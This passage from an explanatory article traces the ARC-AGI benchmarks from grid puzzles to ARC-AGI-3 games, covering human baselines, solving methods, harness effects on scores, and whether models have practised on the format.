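| 0 0 0 0 | 0 2 0 0 | 5 0 0 0 | 5 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 5 | 0 8 0 5 |
| 0 0 0 0 | 0 2 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 5 0 0 | 0 5 0 0 |

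In the first example, a red cell (2) grows into a red column. The rule could be "paint the second column red" or "extend the coloured cell downwards". In the other example, a green cell (3) extends down a different column, which rules out the first rule. This example also suggests that grey stops the line. The test grid has two coloured cells, light blue (8) and yellow (4). Each extends downwards until it meets grey.

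The examples don't determine this answer, because light blue and yellow never appear in them and the rule "only red and green cells extend downwards" fits them equally well. To get the expected answer, a solver has to treat the colour as a variable. People do this without noticing, but nothing leads a network that starts with a one-hot code for colours to do the same.

### What "100%" means for people

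Two people who tested the private puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every puzzle. But they were not a sample of the public. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a study in which 1,729 people recruited online averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on a harder public set.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the same format but used rules that take several steps or depend on context. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the designers wanted fewer puzzles that near-trivial methods could solve, and they tested the benchmark on more than 400 people. The leaderboard lists human performance as 100%, which means only that at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. The LessWrong post estimates that the average person solved 53% or less of the puzzles used to rank commercial models. *OpenAI's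 o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a forum post from 2025, gives an average of 60%, apparently for a different selection of puzzles.

Even these averages may understate what people can do. Participants had 90 minutes in total and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, so they had a financial incentive to abandon hard ones quickly. Some puzzles are also deliberately ambiguous, which is one reason for allowing two attempts.

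### From 3% to over 90%

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests. It ranks commercial models on a *semi-private* set of puzzles, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the companies' servers. Competition entries face a fully private set under strict limits on computing, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of commercial models. The table follows scores on version 2:

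| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | OpenAI's o3, medium effort | 3.0% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, the competition winner (private set) | 24.0% |
| Late 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in a harness by the company Poetiq | 54% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | 90.4% |

The last figure comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which also gives a score of 97.5% on version 1. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 90% on both versions in the same month. These scores are well above the average person's.

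Progress on version 1 was slower. The winner of its first competition, in 2020, got about 20% on the private set, and the best entry in 2024 got 53.5%. Making language models larger did little by itself. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that models which answer without working through a problem still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026. The methods that succeeded all do extra computation on each puzzle after receiving it.

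The oldest of them is *program search*. A solver generates many candidate rules as short programs, runs each one on the example inputs and discards any that give the wrong output. The 2020 winner combined handwritten operations. In later systems, a language model proposes the candidates as Python code or English instructions, then revises them to fix their mistakes. Poetiq's harness, which puts a commercial model through such a loop, added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score but raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. In the made-up puzzle, though, a program for "only red and green cells extend downwards" would pass both checks and fail the test.

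Reasoning models do much of this proposing and checking in their own written steps. OpenAI's o1 and o3 made the first large gains on version 1 this way. Longer reasoning usually helps, but not every puzzle needs it. On one version 1 puzzle, Chollet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro wrote 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think, a mode that reasons for longer, wrote 138,000.

*Test-time training* changes the network's weights for each new puzzle. Given three example pairs, a program can hide one output, train the network to produce it from its input and the other two pairs, and then repeat this for each of the others. Back-propagation adjusts the weights during these exercises, before the network attempts the test grid. The top entries of 2024 and 2025 both relied on this method. Such a network has therefore trained on examples of the new rule before it answers. Marcus complained about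 systems that need extensive retraining whenever circumstances change. Here, retraining requires only a few examples, although NVARC's network had also been trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles.

### Small networks and what their designers add

Some small networks use no pre-training. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has seven million weights, while commercial language models have many billions. It keeps a draft answer and a separate list of working numbers. It revises the draft up to 16 times, updating the working numbers several times before each revision. It scored 45% on version 1 and 8% on version 2. Repeating one small operation had also helped Schwarzschild and colleagues' networks with larger mazes.

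CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 weights. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains on that puzzle alone, for about 20 minutes on a single graphics card. It scored 20% on version 1's evaluation set and 4% on version 2. Training tries to minimise the length of a description of the puzzle's grids, counting both the network and any extra information needed to reproduce the grids. A network that captures the rule "extend the coloured cell downwards" needs less extra information than one that stores every cell separately.

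Marcus's explanation is that training a network to reduce error on its examples does not favour the general rule over others that fit them. CompressARC favours short descriptions, and a general rule often makes for a shorter one. It still learns by back-propagation, starting from random weights and without practising on other puzzles. But it fails on four out of five puzzles in version 1, so favouring short descriptions is far from sufficient.

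CompressARC also starts with some built-in structure. Its design is *equivariant*, which means that certain changes to the input produce matching changes in the output. For instance, swapping red and blue throughout a puzzle swaps them in the answer too. The network doesn't have to learn that colours are interchangeable, because its architecture treats them alike.

Other teams supply the same assumption through the data, using a technique called *augmentation*. They rotate or reflect all the grids of a puzzle, or rename the colours consistently, to make new puzzles that follow an equivalent rule. A square grid has eight rotations and reflections, counting the original. With black kept fixed, there are 9! = 362,880 ways to reassign the other nine colours. Combined, these give about 2.9 million versions of one puzzle. In some versions of the made-up example, light blue and yellow cells extend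 downwards, so a network that trains on enough versions can't rely on a rule about red and green.

Some designs also build in the layout of the grid. The 2025 runner-up, the ARChitects, used a language model adapted to two dimensions, so it didn't have to work out from a line of text which cells lie above which. The team also scored candidate answers from several perspectives. If a solver gives matching answers to a puzzle and its rotated copy, the answer is more likely to follow a real rule.

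The added structure helps a network ignore irrelevant differences, which is much of what a new rule requires, though it doesn't supply the rule of any particular puzzle. The results show that a modest amount of such structure can replace a great deal of pre-training, at least on version 1. Both small networks scored about four-fifths lower on version 2. Because the networks had this help, the results don't show that back-propagation discovers such rules unaided.

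### When a benchmark becomes practice material

Keeping puzzles secret protects a test against memorisation, but models can still train on similar puzzles. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes how a company could set up this training. A model generates new puzzles in the ARC format and tries to solve them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that worked. Millions of such puzzles could cover the range of likely rules so densely that the secret ones would contain little new.

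The foundation believes that something like this happened with versions 1 and 2, whether or not the companies intended it. Its evidence is reasoning by Gemini 3 Deep Think that refers to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". The prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC, yet the model matched those numbers to the same colours the benchmark does.

This shows that the model's training data included ARC data or discussions of it. The colour code is widely available on the web, so the model could have learned it without Google training it on artificial puzzles. Even such training wouldn't make the scores worthless. Lake and Baroni's meta-learning network learned to use new words through practice of this kind, but only in the ways it had practised. High scores on version 2 may likewise depend on practice with coloured grids, and a test in the same format can't rule this out.

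### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nobody explains what the controls do or what counts as winning. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

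The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid resemblance to existing games. They also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. The designers published 25 games and kept back 110 harder ones, which they designed to be unlike the public games.

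The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take. For each completed level,

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

where *h* is the median number of actions among people who completed the level and *a* is the system's number. If people need 10 actions and the system takes 100, it scores (10/100)² = 1%. With 20 actions it would score 25%. A system can earn slightly more than 100% on a level by beating the median, but this can't make up for levels it doesn't complete. Thinking costs nothing, however long it takes. Restarting a level does count as an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026).

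Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A system that matches people on the first four levels and never finishes the fifth gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 66.7%. A system that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as people gets only 25%, although it has arguably learned more of the game.

To save money, official runs end when a system has used five times as many actions on a level as humans use. A completed level therefore earns at least (1/5)² = 4%. The first models scored below 1% overall, which slowness alone can't explain. They must have failed to complete most levels.

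People found the games harder than the slogan "100% solvable" suggests. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 458 members of the public, who could try each game only once. At least two people completed each game. But on the 25 public games, which are easier than the rest, only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) got through all the levels. All ten people who tried one of the games finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

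*momom2's Shortform*, a set of forum posts, objects that the scoring guarantees people a high score, penalizes anything less than human performance and comes close to testing only whether a system matches the best human. The complaint about the baseline is fair, because *h* leaves out everyone who failed the level. The original baseline was even stricter, since it used the second-best player. In April 2026 the foundation changed this to the median, partly because one lucky early choice could decide the best human result. The change raised scores by at most half a percentage point, so it doesn't explain the much larger gains that followed.

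### Where the models of spring 2026 went wrong

The best model at the release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which came out soon afterwards, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 of these two models' runs on the public games.

The most common problem was that a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By the sixth step, Opus had identified the keys that turned and dipped the container, but it never combined the two actions into a plan.

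Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and wasted actions on moves that would make sense only in those games. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about combining keys as Breakout. These analogies are based on how the objects look rather than how they relate to each other. Gentner reports that people, too, often rely on surface resemblance when they look for a parallel.

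Like Zhou and Riis's champions at Nim, a model sometimes won a level without having learned the general rule. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while working from the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The next level required the real mechanic, pushing shapes into matching places, but Opus kept clicking on the targets.

Opus tended to fail by settling on a wrong theory and acting on it confidently. GPT-5.5 more often named the right idea but then moved on to others. In a game about mirror images, it identified the reflection but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger and the Tower of Hanoi.

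This analysis is more useful for illustrating errors than for counting them. AI coding assistants compared the runs with a written strategy for each game, and a person then checked the findings by hand. The normal test didn't return GPT-5.5's reasoning, so its explanations came from a special mode in which it was prompted to describe its thinking. As with the rules models produced for ConceptARC, these explanations may not describe what determined the moves.

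### What the harness changes

Researchers at Duke University built a harness that lets a model write Python code to look through its own past moves. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but on the game bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it. The ARC-AGI-3 paper cites this as clear evidence that gains from such harnesses don't carry over from games their designers have seen to games they haven't. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* also describes the game with the high score as a known one.

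The evidence is less clear than that. According to the paper, the researchers worked with three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and had no access to the other public games at the time. If so, tr87 and bp35 were both new to them, and the harness helped on one unfamiliar game but not the other. The games also differ in difficulty, since six of 12 people finished tr87 but only two of 14 finished bp35. Still, the comparison shows that, with the same weights, the software around a model can make an enormous difference on one game and none on another.

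A harness can also lower a model's score. The official one passes a model's written reply on to the next turn but discards its private reasoning. For *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept that reasoning and had the model summarise older material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 38.3% with these settings, against 7.8% in the official harness. That is nearly five times as high, whereas OpenAI's title says the scores tripled, so the two figures probably differ in games or conditions. This makes it doubtful that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5.

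Chollet replied that companies may not use a harness made for the benchmark, but may use general settings available to every customer if they report the settings and their cost. This rule seems sensible. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, and a test that erases a model's reasoning after every action measures note-taking as well as learning.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now separates the two conditions. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves its reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, gives results for both on the semi-private games:

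| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the harness added almost 60 points at medium effort. With its reasoning preserved, Astra did about equally well at every effort level in the table. Its lower scores in the Standard harness were apparently due mostly to lacking a record of its own thinking, rather than to being unable to work out the rules.

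### How to read the rise

The best score in the official Standard harness rose from 0.50% in March to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July, then to 62.7% for Astra in September. If the games test what their designers intended, models are rapidly closing the gap with people. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, though this figure must refer to the Provider Adapter, since such play would have earned far more than 62.7% in the Standard harness. The errors of the spring also seem to have become rarer. ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. Opus 5 had written equations for reflections, committing to a rule in a way that GPT-5.5 failed to do in the game about mirror images.

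The benchmark may also have become a training target, as the grid puzzles probably did. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. It cites results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way.

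One would expect that from practice on a genre, but two games are very little evidence. Greg Kamradt, who runs tests for ARC Prize, replied that the weak result could be an isolated setback, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a far lower total score. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness more broadly, though far less than on ARC-AGI-3. So practice may explain some of the rise, but not all of it. Scores on the public games are much less informative. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system with a reported score of 100% on them, but ARC Prize has also released a program that gets 100% by replaying human moves.

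The remaining gap may instead be in efficiency, which Chollet set out to measure. Astra is now more efficient than the median person in actions, but not in money. Its score of 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while people in the human study received very roughly $20 for each game they tried. On the grid puzzles, however, GPT-5.2 reached 52.9% on version 2 for $1.90 a puzzle, according to the LessWrong post, less than the $5 that people earned for solving one. Costs also vary widely between systems that do equally well. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, found differences in efficiency of more than a thousandfold.

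Chollet's definition also takes into account knowledge and experience, which the ARC-AGI-3 score leaves out. People come to these games with a lifetime of handling objects and perhaps some years of playing video games. Astra has had its pre-training and whatever practice OpenAI gave it on similar games, and outsiders don't know how much that was. If the practice was extensive, Astra could need fewer actions than people and still be much less efficient at acquiring skills in Chollet's sense. Testing the same model on new games in a format its developers could not have prepared for would help show whether this is the case.
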